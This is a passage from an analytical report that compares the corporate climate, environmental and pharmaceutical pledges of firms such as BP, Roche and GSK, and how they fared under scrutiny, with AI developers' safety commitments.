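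*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a formal incentive for AI developers to disclose violations. A company that discovered a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. A company that only announced it was abandoning a safeguard would not meet the correction requirement.

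### When a promise is too cheap to leave

The pledge calculation assumes a fixed chance that the company will have to change a promise, and counts only what the company gains or loses. It therefore leaves out the harm to everyone else when a company gives up a good safeguard because it loses little by doing so.

Suppose that the company has already made its pledge and that keeping the safeguard would cost it 4. With a = 0.6, dropping it quietly would cost 6 on average. If R, the cost of announcing the change, is 5, the company keeps the safeguard. If R is 3, it announces that it is dropping the safeguard and saves 1. If the safeguard would have spared the public harm worth 20, the public loses far more than the company gains, even though the company was open about the change. Harsh coverage of open revisions can therefore protect existing promises, though it can also discourage new ones.

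Trade negotiators face a similar problem. Most trade agreements contain an escape clause that lets a country temporarily suspend its obligations. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that countries must face a penalty for using the clause. If the penalty is too small, countries use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves nothing, but if it is too large, a country under severe political pressure at home abandons the whole agreement. They find that a moderate penalty makes agreements more durable and easier to reach.

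In trade, a country that backs out of a commitment often has to compensate its partners. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that raised one barrier was expected to lower another or accept equivalent barriers from its partners. An AI company could similarly offer a new safeguard of similar value when it withdraws an old one. Anthropic's Risk Reports might count as partial compensation for dropping its promise to pause, although the company chose the replacement itself, whereas trading partners negotiate compensation in advance.

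Critics could also make R depend on what the company is giving up, by being lenient when tests have shown a safeguard to be useless and severe when it has worked. This would ease the conflict between protecting old promises and encouraging new ones, but critics would have to judge the safeguard itself, which is much harder than noticing that a promise has changed.

The calculation also assumes that making no pledge has no downside, though competitors may respond to the refusal. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing to build a dominant AI system. Skipping safety work is faster and cheaper but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. Each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer may be punished for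 committing and then skipping safety work, but not for openly declining to commit.

In this model, punishing everyone who takes risks can do harm, because some risks are worth taking. If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, developers' private interests conflict with the collective interest only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues found that punishing only broken commitments improved safety in that range more than punishment alone did, without suppressing worthwhile risks outside it. However, they count only the developer's own lost winnings as the harm from a disaster. If a disaster also hurt the public, it would justify more caution at lower risks and make it harder to excuse a developer because it had promised nothing.

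The numbers in the pledge calculation would not stay fixed in practice either. A good reason for a change can lower R, as the experiments with presidents suggest, and one exposed quiet drop may lead reporters to watch a company's other promises more closely, which raises a. The company also has to guess these numbers before it makes a pledge. With R = 5, a company that puts the chance of detection at 30% when it is really 60% will make the pledge and plan to drop it quietly, expecting to gain 0.5, but it will lose 1 on average.

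## Evidence from corporate climate and environmental pledges

Large companies have made public climate pledges for far longer than AI developers have made safety pledges, and journalists, campaigners and regulators have attacked many of the climate pledges as greenwashing. If criticism makes companies go quiet, there should be signs of it among these companies. Consultants have surveyed companies about whether they now say less, and academics have compared what companies disclose with what they could have disclosed. The academic studies are better evidence, though the surveys get more press attention.

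### What companies told South Pole

Many press stories about greenhushing trace back to surveys by South Pole, a Swiss company that develops carbon credits and advises businesses on climate. For South Pole's *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022), a market research firm questioned 1,220 organisations in August 2022. All had someone in charge of sustainability or social responsibility, and nearly all had more than 1,000 employees. About 72% said they had set a science-based target, an emissions goal meant to match what climate science requires. News coverage focused on the 23% of all respondents that had set such a target but did not plan to publicise it, which is about a third of those with a target.

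A company can't keep an approved target secret, because the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves the targets, publishes them on its website. The company can only leave the target out of its own advertising and press releases. Some respondents may not have had an approved target. In the oil and gas industry, 82% said they had one, although the initiative was refusing most companies in that industry.

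South Pole wrote that it was unclear exactly why companies kept quiet about their targets. It suggested that they might fear criticism from the media and campaigners, doubt that they could meet the targets, or think the targets too ordinary to announce. A Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2022) was more definite, attributing the silence to executives' fear of being accused of greenwashing. It also said that all the companies had net-zero targets, but South Pole's figure was 87%.

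For its next report, *Destination Zero* (2024), South Pole surveyed 1,400 sustainability executives and declared greenhushing "the new normal". The report's best-known figure, that 58% were reducing their climate communication, applies only to a subset of companies, which South Pole defined in two different ways. The report includes only companies that found communication harder than before, while the press release, *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024), also includes those that found it as hard as before. The report gives a separate figure of 70% for companies listed on a stock exchange.

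| Figure | Who it describes | Implied share of all 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Companies that found communication harder (44% of the sample) | 26% |
| 58% | Companies that found it as hard or harder (about 68%) | 39% |
| 70% | Publicly listed companies (64%) | At least 45% |

These figures cannot all be right, because the third would imply more quiet companies than either of the others even if every unlisted company had kept talking. Grist extended the 70% figure to sustainability-minded companies in general. The safest reading is that between a quarter and two fifths of the sample said they were cutting back. The share that did not plan to publicise a science-based target fell from 23% in 2022 to 18%, which is hard to reconcile with companies growing quieter.

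The later survey asked companies why they were saying less. Among those cutting back, 57% cited changing regulation or industry requirements, 45% scrutiny from customers, 43% a lack of data to support their claims, 41% media scrutiny and 38% investors. Roughly 10% to 16% of the whole sample thus gave media scrutiny as a reason. These figures depend on companies knowing and admitting their motives, and it is more comfortable to blame a new rule than to admit to weak data.

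Environmental services companies, such as renewable energy and recycling firms, were more likely to be cutting back (88%) than oil and gas companies (72%). *Destination Zero* suggests that a company founded on a green promise has more to lose from criticism. The pattern resembles Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that pressure silences the companies expected to have the best records, although the survey did not check companies' actual records.

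South Pole has a commercial interest in this issue because it sells carbon credits and advice, which companies have less reason to buy if they expect to be attacked for talking about the results.

### Silence or correction

The NewClimate Institute, a research organisation that assesses corporate climate plans, thinks South Pole misread what was happening. Its report *Greenhushing* found no sign of greenhushing in more than 70 corporate strategies analysed since 2022. Companies were mostly withdrawing carbon-neutrality claims they could not support. Danone, for example, stopped making such claims for brands like Evian and pledged to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030. Volvo Group dropped claims about particular factories and set targets for its wider value chain that outsiders could check.

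A manager at either company could truthfully have told South Pole that it was making fewer climate claims, even though the public would have been better informed. Similarly, an AI developer that stopped advertising its models as "safe" after criticism and published its test results instead would be claiming less while giving readers more information.

NewClimate also objected that nobody had checked the survey answers independently. But its own evidence has gaps. It defined greenhushing as backsliding from transparent and well-supported communication, which excludes companies that withdraw dubious claims. It relied on published strategies, so it could not detect work that companies never mention. Its sample consisted of major companies that critics were already watching.

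The most closely watched companies may be the least able to go quiet about their climate pledges. An expert interviewed by the World Economic Forum (2022) said about 160 large companies were thought to produce 80% of global emissions. He doubted that many of them would stop discussing their pledges, since all were under heavy scrutiny. He expected silence to be more of a problem among smaller firms, and among larger ones outside the United States and Europe. Advanced AI development is similarly concentrated in a few closely watched companies. If the comparison holds, criticism is more likely to silence a small developer than OpenAI or Google.

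### Companies that keep good news to themselves

It is hard to tell from a survey whether a company is keeping quiet or has nothing to report. Carlos and Lewis avoided this problem by studying companies that an outside body had already certified, so any company that left the certification out of its reports did so by choice. Some, including Advanced Micro Devices, sometimes omitted it to avoid looking hypocritical.

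In their summary for LSE, Carlos and Lewis warn activists and policymakers that efforts to monitor companies could "stifle the very practices they intend to encourage". Their evidence that companies keep quiet about these practices is stronger than their evidence that companies cut back on them. A company that leaves a certification out of its report still holds it, and may go on doing whatever earned it. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* describes Australian firms that measure, reduce and offset their emissions to be certified carbon neutral, then don't advertise it. The harm comes later, if competitors feel less pressure to follow or managers stop paying for work that brings no credit. Omitting an achievement also differs from withdrawing a promise, because it doesn't free the company to behave worse.

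### Scrutiny and what companies disclose

In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Marquis, Toffel and Zhou examined whether scrutiny reduces selective disclosure, in which a company publishes many of its less harmful environmental figures and leaves out the worst ones. They studied 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007.

They scored each company by subtracting one share from another:

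selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental damage those indicators cover

Suppose a railway company's operations produce 27 pollutants and it publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 account for only 51% of the estimated damage, the company scores 0.30, the difference between the two shares. The five pollutants it left out cause about half the damage, so the company looks more open than it is. A company that published figures for only its most harmful pollutants would have a negative score. The average was −0.10, so companies leaned slightly towards disclosing their most harmful pollutants.

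More environmentally damaging companies were less selective in what they disclosed. A company one standard deviation more damaging than average scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation on that scale. Marquis and colleagues attribute this to scrutiny, since heavy polluters might have more to gain from greenwashing but also attract more attention and are more likely to be caught.

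The researchers tested this explanation by comparing countries. The number of environmental groups per head made no clear difference for companies in general, but it did for heavy polluters. A company one standard deviation more damaging than average scored about 0.09 lower where such groups were scarce and 0.12 lower where they were common. Civil liberties and political rights had a similar but slightly weaker effect. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange, which usually have to meet stricter reporting rules, were also less selective, with an average score of −0.106 compared with −0.051 for the rest.

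This supports the view that criticism makes companies more honest, but the differences between countries are small, and the study provides little evidence about the press. Press freedom was included only as a control and showed no clear effect. It also tends to go with civil liberties, so the data cannot separate the influence of journalists from that of campaigners and ordinary citizens.

The main result may have another explanation. Greenhouse gases cause most of the estimated damage from a steel or cement maker, so such a company can get a low score just by publishing its greenhouse gas emissions, which many companies report anyway. Comparing companies within the same industry reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

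The score also doesn't distinguish companies that publish nothing from those that publish everything, because both get zero. When Marquis and colleagues left out the companies that disclosed nothing, their results hardly changed, so the findings hold for companies that do report. But they did not test whether scrutiny leads other companies to stop reporting. Scrutiny could have made the remaining reports more honest and also reduced their number, as Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts.

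### Canada's greenwashing law

A change in Canadian law produced a much clearer case of silence. In June 2024, Parliament amended the Competition Act to require companies advertising the environmental benefits of their business to show that they had "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". The penalty for a first violation could reach C$10 million or three times the benefit gained from the claim, whichever was greater. If the benefit could not reasonably be calculated, the limit could reach 3% of the company's worldwide revenue. From June 2025, campaign groups and other private parties could also ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring cases.

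The Pathways Alliance, a group of six large oil sands producers that was promoting a carbon capture project, removed the content from its website and social media as the amendment became law. It blamed uncertainty about the new rules. Some of its members also took down their own environmental material.

The timing and the alliance's explanation leave little doubt that the law prompted the deletion. Greenpeace Canada had complained to the Competition Bureau about the alliance's advertising in 2023, but the alliance kept promoting its plans through a year of criticism and an official investigation. This is only one group of companies, but it suggests that legal risk can make a company stop talking about its plans when hostile coverage has not.

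One reason is that lawyers and press officers face different problems. A press officer can answer a critical article, and can usually guess which claims will attract one. A lawyer who does not know how a tribunal will interpret a new phrase in the law, and who faces a penalty in the millions, may find it safest to take everything down. Because blanket deletion removes accurate statements along with false ones, the amount of deleted text cannot show how much greenwashing there had been. A useful study would use archived pages to check how well the evidence supported each claim, and see which claims companies restored after the Competition Bureau issued its final guidance in June 2025. It would also need to compare these companies with similar producers in the United States, where the law had not changed.

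Royal Bank of Canada's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is going quiet about a pledge or correcting it. In April 2025, the bank dropped its goal of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance by the end of that year, citing the changes to the Competition Act. It also said it had reviewed its methods and might not have measured some of this finance properly. South Pole could reasonably have counted the decision as greenhushing, and NewClimate as the withdrawal of an unsupported claim.

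In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government proposed to loosen the greenwashing provisions by removing the reference to an internationally recognised methodology and stopping private parties from bringing cases under them. It argued that parts of the law were creating uncertainty for investors and leading some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. Companies would still have to substantiate their claims, but the changes would remove some of what had made the risk so hard to judge.

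### Fear of political attack

By 2025, American companies also had political reasons to keep quiet. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) reports that when a journalist asked to profile a large company's electric vehicles, an employee refused, explaining, "Trump hates EVs. We don't want a target on our backs." It also reports that Florida's attorney general subpoenaed CDP and the Science Based Targets initiative as members of a supposed "climate cartel".

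The company with the electric vehicles feared attention because it really was doing climate work, and no one was accusing it of exaggerating. A company worried about greenwashing charges can protect itself by checking its claims and publishing better evidence, which can make its reports more accurate. But better evidence would only have given this company's political opponents more to attack, and fear of such attacks mostly leads companies to publish shorter reports.

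Most measures of corporate silence don't separate the withholding of true information from the removal of misleading claims. Trellis cites a Bloomberg analysis that found mentions of sustainability terms on large American companies' earnings calls fell by 76% in three years. During that period Donald Trump returned to office, and companies also faced a run of legal challenges to green claims. The meat companies Tyson and JBS, for instance, settled complaints by agreeing to tone down or remove "net zero" claims. Trump's return took true information out of circulation, while the legal challenges probably removed some that was misleading.

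In South Pole's survey for 2023, 56% of American companies said that climate communication had become less difficult, and 60% were doing more of it. In France, which had strict rules on green claims, 82% were cutting back. American conservatives were already attacking climate-minded investors, but Grist noted that this had hurt asset managers such as BlackRock more than ordinary companies. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison with 2025, but most American companies in the survey were apparently still willing to talk about climate before the political risk grew.

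Companies usually kept their climate commitments even when they talked about them less. Hawkins and Cooper studied 75 global companies for Harvard Business Review in 2025. According to illuminem, 13% had retreated from their climate commitments, while 85% were maintaining or accelerating their efforts. Trellis reports that only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them. The others were not necessarily hiding anything, since a company can keep an old pledge on its website without repeating it. The 13% amounts to only about ten companies, but a larger sample shows a similar pattern. Among the more than 4,000 companies that reported targets to CDP in 2024, 37% were raising their ambitions and 16% were lowering them, according to CleanTechnica's *Greenhushing* (2025).

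Banks and insurers were a partial exception. All the financial institutions in the 75-company study had left climate alliances, giving up a promise made with competitors, though they may have kept many of their own policies. Such promises matter because each member can point to the others when its own managers complain about the cost. The joint pledges that AI companies made in Seoul rest partly on the same reasoning.

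AI developers can also face both kinds of criticism at once. In February 2026, reporters criticised Anthropic for weakening a safety pledge in the same week that the Pentagon attacked it for keeping limits on military use. If a company in that position wrote a vaguer policy the following year, a researcher would need to know which critics it was trying to satisfy before attributing the change to press coverage.

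### BP's production target

BP revised its best-known climate promise twice, and both revisions made headlines. In August 2020, under its new chief executive Bernard Looney, the company said it would cut oil and gas production to 40% below 2019 levels by 2030. The target excluded its stake in the Russian company Rosneft, but it was still remarkable for an oil company because it meant shrinking the business that earned most of its money.

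| Announcement | Production goal for 2030 | BP's shares that day | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 40% below 2019 | Rose by more than 6% | Large quarterly loss; dividend cut in half |
| February 2023 | 25% below 2019 | Rose by about 8% | Record annual profit of almost $28 billion; higher dividend |
| February 2025 | 2.3–2.5 million barrels a day, or about 4% to 12% below 2019 | Slipped | More spending on oil and gas; large cuts to low-carbon investment |

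BP made the 2023 revision openly. It argued that the world needed secure supplies of oil and gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and said it would also spend more on its low-carbon businesses. Much of the coverage reported the weaker target alongside the record profit, which made the company look greedy as well as inconsistent. Several British pension funds complained that BP had changed a plan that 88% of shareholder votes had supported the year before. At the annual meeting in April 2023, almost 10% of votes went against reappointing the chairman, Helge Lund.

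The 8% rise in BP's share price was a much more welcome response. BP announced the new target along with its profits and a higher dividend, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the target. Shares had also risen in 2020, when BP made the original promise. But the rise would have reassured any manager who expected investors to punish the retreat.

BP dropped what was left of the target despite the criticism and the protest vote. Reuters reported the decision in October 2024, citing unnamed sources. The company confirmed it the following February, when Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, said that BP had gone "too far, too fast" in its move away from fossil fuels. Investors who wanted higher returns had more influence over BP than reporters did. By the time of Auchincloss's statement, BP's shares had lagged behind its rivals' for years, and Elliott Management, an investor known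 for demanding changes at companies, had built a large stake.

At the next annual meeting, about 24% of votes went against Lund, who had already said he would leave. Some shareholders were angry that BP had not let them vote on the new strategy. Others may have been unhappy with the company's performance, so the result does not reliably measure the backlash against the broken promise.

BP's next promises were as specific as the old ones. It gave a range for oil and gas production in 2030, and set targets for cash flow, debt, returns and the sale of $20 billion in assets by the end of 2027. After years of bad coverage, the company was still publishing numbers that critics could check. But the targets now covered subjects that its largest investors cared about, and the new production figure no longer required a deep cut.

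## Evidence from pharmaceutical companies' pledges

Drug companies have made public promises about sharing trial data, holding down prices and paying doctors. Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others. Anyone can look up a drug's list price, and a doctor who receives a speaking fee knows which company paid it. But a researcher who receives thousands of pages of trial data may not know what the company left out.

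### Roche and the Tamiflu data

The Swiss company Roche makes Tamiflu, an influenza treatment. Before the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it, and health authorities in several countries said it would reduce complications. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of these claims to a single analysis of ten trials that Roche had run. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of the same trials and had concluded that they did not show fewer complications.

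Doshi and colleagues were updating a review of Tamiflu for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. In October 2009 they asked Roche for its data, and the company refused because another group was already working on a similar analysis. Roche also proposed a confidentiality agreement that would have barred the reviewers from even mentioning it, and they declined to sign.

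That December, the medical journal BMJ and Britain's Channel 4 News reported on the dispute. Roche replied in the BMJ that it would make "full study reports" of the ten trials available "within the coming days" to doctors and scientists with a legitimate use for them. Two months of private requests had failed, so the publicity very probably prompted the promise.

Press coverage did not get Roche to keep its promise. Roche supplied about 3,200 pages, and the reviewers did not realise at first that this was only part of what it had promised. A single full report can run to thousands of pages because it includes the trial's protocol, analysis plan and detailed tables of results. Roche had left out the protocols, among other things. In 2011 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which regulates drugs in the European Union, gave the reviewers tens of thousands of further pages in response to a freedom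 of information request. The reviewers learned from the documents that serious adverse events had occurred in some trials whose published papers did not report them.

Roche kept changing its reasons for withholding the rest. In June 2010 it said it had thought the reviewers were satisfied. In August it cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property, and questioned whether some of the reviewers were independent. By April 2011 it was telling the reviewers, "You have all the detail you need".

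In the August letter, Roche also complained that the first requests for data had come from journalists and that the reviewers were now copying journalists into their emails. This is weak evidence that hostile coverage made the company less open, because Roche had refused to share the data before the coverage began and offered many other excuses.

Doshi and colleagues were still waiting for the reports in April 2012, 28 months after Roche had promised them within days. *Risk of Publication Bias in Therapeutic Interventions for COVID-19* reports that Cochrane obtained the data only many years after first asking. Meanwhile, the promise had made the problem look solved. A 2010 review, *Reporting bias in medical research*, ended its account of the dispute by reporting that Roche had agreed to give access.

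Publicity has sometimes led companies to release the documents themselves. In 2009, when the German medical assessment institute IQWiG was evaluating the antidepressant reboxetine, the manufacturer handed over the relevant study reports only after what *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* calls "an intense public debate". Roche's critics had the harder task of keeping people interested after the company had apparently given in.

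A legally binding promise worked better. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed as part of a lawsuit to post details of all its clinical trials online. Outside researchers used previously unpublished results from these postings to argue that its diabetes drug Avandia harmed the heart, and the EMA suspended the drug in 2010. GSK could not easily back out of a legal agreement, and because it had to publish the results to everyone at once, it could not haggle with individual researchers over what they needed.

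### Trial results after STAT's investigation

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, normally within a year. Although this is a legal duty rather than a pledge, many sponsors treated it as optional for years. The requirement is useful here because anyone can count the missing results before and after a burst of bad publicity.

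In December 2015 the health news site STAT published an investigation by the reporter Charles Piller into who was breaking the law. The University of Pittsburgh, the University of Pennsylvania, Stanford and the University of California, San Diego were among the worst offenders. Each had posted results late or not at all at least 95% of the time, according to the reprint in CASW Showcase's *Storygram*. BioPharma Dive noted that the FDA had not collected any of the $25 billion in fines that STAT calculated it could have imposed.

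STAT repeated its analysis two years later. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *STAT: Research institutions improve clinical trial results reporting*, universities as a whole had increased the share of trials they reported from 58% to 77%. In a group that STAT had criticised in 2015, including Stanford, Pittsburgh and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, the share rose from 35% to 76%.

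The extra gain of 22 percentage points at these institutions may overstate the effect of naming them. They had the largest backlogs, so they had the most room to improve. Becker's also describes them as among the institutions "that improved the most", so the average probably leaves out some that STAT had named to little effect. Even with the extra gain, these institutions only caught up with the rest, and four in ten trials were still late.

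In late 2016 the government also published a rule that settled long-running disputes over which trials the law covered. A separate policy let the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, withdraw money from institutions that ignored their duties. Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency* reported that both would take effect in January 2017, between STAT's two counts. A university that posted its missing results that year may have been worried about its reputation, its grants or both.

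### What the law achieved without fines

The new rule made it possible to list every trial whose results were due. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found 4,209 such trials in September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of these trials on time and 63.8% in total, leaving 1,523 with none. The FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by then, but there was no public record that it had imposed any. It told the researchers that it hoped for voluntary compliance.

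Even so, the legal duty seems to have mattered. Sponsors posted far more results as the one-year deadline approached, which they would have had little reason to do if they were ignoring the law altogether. British universities are a rough comparison, because almost none of their trials fall under the American law, although under World Health Organization guidance they should still post results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of their trials had no results on the register in October 2020. The universities will have published some of the findings in journals instead, so the comparison understates how much they shared.

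Publicity is harder to credit with improving reporting. DeVito and colleagues run a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor, and calculates the fines the government could have charged. The site was already running in 2018, but the share of trials reported on time did not rise between July 2018 and September 2019, so a public list on its own apparently did little in that period.

Later figures are more encouraging. Bruckner (2021) cites data from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group that tracked 40 leading American universities by name, showing that their reporting rate rose from 69% to 93% in two years. This happened before the NIH began enforcing its policy more firmly, so it is probably the best evidence that outside pressure worked. But the rise may have had other causes, since a court ruled in February 2020 that the law also covered many older trials,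 and the journal Science published its own critical investigation in the same period.

When officials acted, they got quick results. Harvard Catalyst's *NIH toughens enforcement of delayed clinical trials reporting* says the NIH brought 235 researchers into compliance between July and November 2022. The FDA has moved more slowly. On 30 March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers after finding no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

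The table compares these figures with some from France. European law allows the authorities there to fine sponsors, but they rarely do, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). The studies counted trials in different ways, so only large differences between the figures are meaningful.

| Trials | Legal duty to post results | Results posted |
|---|---|---|
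| 30 British universities, 2020 | Almost never | About 10% |
| All trials due under the clarified US rule, 2019 | Yes | 64% |
| Trials the FDA thinks are very likely covered, 2026 | Yes | About 70% |
| 40 leading US universities, 2021 | Yes, with campaigners tracking each one | 93% |
| French public trials completed in 2021 | Yes | 21% within three years |
| French private trials completed in 2021 | Yes | 69% within three years |

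Companies do better than public institutions in both countries. In the American data, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after allowing for other differences between the trials. DeVito and colleagues think experience and good internal procedures help. A drug company also needs the FDA's approval to sell its products and must certify when it applies that it has met the reporting rules, so it has a good deal to lose even if no one ever fines it.

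Once a trial was overdue, though, a company was less likely than a university to report it eventually. DeVito and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps universities mostly miss deadlines through neglect and will report when pressed, while companies, which have departments to handle reporting, have more often decided not to publish. If so, publicity will work better on careless organizations than on those with something to hide.

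### Drug prices under the threat of reform

In 1990 the American drug company Merck pledged not to raise its prices faster than inflation. The next year it publicly scolded its competitors for their large increases. None of the other major companies joined it.

The companies changed their minds when price controls became a real possibility. Bill Clinton campaigned on health care reform in 1992, and in January 1993 he put Hillary Clinton in charge of a task force to design it. By March, nine companies, including Merck, had made similar pledges, and twelve more followed during the year. Leaks that spring suggested that the task force favoured price controls. Drug company shares fell by over 40% relative to the market in the year the task force was preparing its plan.

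The industry's trade association worried that companies would leave the sacrifice to others. It asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce the pledge, with independent audits and rules for dealing with companies that broke it. The department refused in October 1993 because competitors who agree on prices normally break antitrust law.

Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, studied the companies' pricing. They used monthly list prices for 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs from 1989 to 1996, and data on what buyers paid for antibiotics after discounts. List prices are public and discounts mostly are not, so a company that only wanted to look restrained would hold down the list price.

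In the six months to October 1993, companies changed 162 list prices, and 82 of these changes were increases of almost exactly 4.2%. No other period had a cluster nearly as large. The companies had promised to keep to "inflation", but consumer prices had not risen by more than 4% a year since 1991. The only match Ellison and Wolfram could find for the 4.2% figure was the rise in drug makers' own prices during 1992, which the head of the trade association had quoted in a speech. Some companies seem to have chosen a measure of inflation that allowed larger increases.

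This does not prove that the companies broke their word. About three quarters of the list prices in the sample did not change in those six months, so a company could raise some prices by 4.2% and still keep its average increase below inflation. A reporter who saw only a few prices could have written an accurate story about either restraint or cheating, depending on which ones they saw.

The effect on what buyers paid was weaker. Antibiotic price changes were slightly more uniform in that period than at any other time, but hardly more so than six months earlier. Ellison and Wolfram could not tell whether the companies mainly wanted "window dressing" or had tried to hold down real prices and found it difficult because there were so many products and buyers.

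Companies that earned more from drugs for older people were more likely to have pledged. They were the most exposed to reform, because the government could have controlled prices through Medicare, its health programme for the elderly. They also seem to have been more likely to choose the 4.2% increase, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. In 1992, the same companies had tended to choose larger increases.

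The reform plan began losing support in late 1993, and Congress shelved it in September 1994. Companies that had restrained prices only because of the threat of reform could then have raised them to catch up. Ellison and Wolfram found "little evidence" that the most exposed companies did so. The prices buyers paid for antibiotics fell slightly, on average, in each of the next five half-years. Competition from generic versions may explain much of that decline, and the study cannot show that the pledges held prices down. But it does provide evidence against the idea that companies abandon promises made under pressure as soon as the pressure ends.

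Ellison and Wolfram describe an earlier study that measured press coverage, which their own did not. Erfle and McMillan found that in the late 1970s large American oil companies were more likely to hold down the price of home heating oil, compared with the oil they sold to power stations, when the evening television news was reporting heavily on the oil crisis. Households bought heating oil, so viewers would notice its price. Ellison and Wolfram point out that prices may also have influenced the coverage. Still, the study suggests that news coverage can affect what companies do as well as what they say, and that companies direct their efforts to what the public is likely to notice.

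### GSK's ban on paying doctors

Drug companies have long paid prominent doctors to speak about their products to other doctors. In December 2013, GSK said it would stop doing this, stop paying for doctors to attend medical conferences, and scrap individual sales targets for its staff. *GSK to scrap individual sales targets* (Kirka, 2013) quotes the company's chief executive, Andrew Witty, as saying, "It is patients' interests that always come first."

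GSK had good reason to want a better reputation when it pledged to stop paying doctors. In 2012 it had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US allegations that included improper marketing, and police in China were investigating it for bribery. City A.M.'s *GSK to stop paying doctors in overhaul to marketing plan* called the pledge a first for the industry and "a challenge for its peers to follow suit". Bad press and the legal trouble behind it led GSK to promise more.

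GSK set itself a deadline of early 2016 to end the payments. Fierce Pharma's *Doctor payments back on the table at GlaxoSmithKline* reports that the company completed the change that year, using its own experts as speakers instead. Its rivals continued to pay. On 2 October 2018, under a new chief executive, GSK announced that it would resume the payments in some circumstances.

In a statement titled "GSK updates policy for working with healthcare professionals", GSK said it would pay leading specialists to speak about the science behind certain new products, in a limited number of countries and for a limited time after launch. Outside the United States, it would also cover doctors' travel to its own meetings. It still would not send doctors to conferences. GSK also promised to publish its payments to individual doctors in more countries from 2019. BloombergQuint's *Glaxo Resumes Payments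 to Doctors That Were Halted After U.S. Probe* added that GSK expected to spend much less than before the ban.

GSK's explanation was that it was the only drug company that did not pay doctors to promote its medicines, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Hirschler, reporting for Reuters, confirmed that other companies had not followed GSK's example and noted that several analysts had questioned the pledge. In 2026, Anthropic made much the same argument about its promise to pause. GSK had a stronger case in one respect, because it had kept its ban for more than two years and could say how the ban had hurt its business, whereas Anthropic had never had to pause.

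The headlines again described a reversal. STAT wrote that Glaxo "Turns Back The Clock", according to KFF Health News' *Glaxo Returns To Paying Doctors To Promote Its Drugs* (2018). The trade press ran similar headlines, including Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GSK reverses course on physician payments* and PMLive's *GSK to reverse ‘no KOLs’ policy, admitting it has hit marketing* (KOLs are "key opinion leaders", the industry's term for influential doctors). Few readers would have guessed from these headlines that the ban on conference sponsorship was still in force. Witty had presented the original policy as putting patients first, and GSK was now changing it for a commercial reason. In the experiments by Kreps and her colleagues, people judged that combination especially harshly.

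GSK did not restore the ban after the coverage. Its current policy, *Engaging with healthcare professionals*, still allows payments to expert speakers, and GSK still commits to disclosing them. pharmaphorum's *Calls for 'Sunshine Act' as GSK pays doctors to promote drugs again* reported new demands from critics for a British version of the American law that makes drug companies' payments to doctors public. Such a law would have applied to every company, including those that had made no pledge and so had largely escaped bad press.

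GSK gets some credit for announcing the change, but it could hardly have kept it secret. Its sales staff would have had to invite doctors to speak, and American law would have made any payments in the US public. In the earlier pledge calculation, the chance of detection was therefore close to 100%, and GSK would have gained nothing by dropping the pledge quietly.

### What AI safety commitments have and lack

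Roche promised a specific document by a specific date and still did not deliver it. Specific wording is of little use unless someone presses the company to keep its promise. Some AI commitments are about as specific, such as the Seoul deadline and Anthropic's schedule for Risk Reports. Many others are loosely worded, and the most important ones depend on the company's own judgement of how dangerous a model is. Readers of redacted safety reports also risk repeating the reviewers' experience with Roche's 3,200 pages, because they cannot easily tell how much is missing unless another body, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator, has seen the full version.

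AI companies have persistent critics, including The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, but neither has an equivalent of *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the website run by the Bennett Institute at Oxford. That site was still publishing weekly updates in November 2026, almost eleven years after STAT's first story. Its software can produce them because the law specifies which trials' results are due and when. Anyone building an AI version would first have to establish what each company had promised, and the companies would dispute many of the entries.

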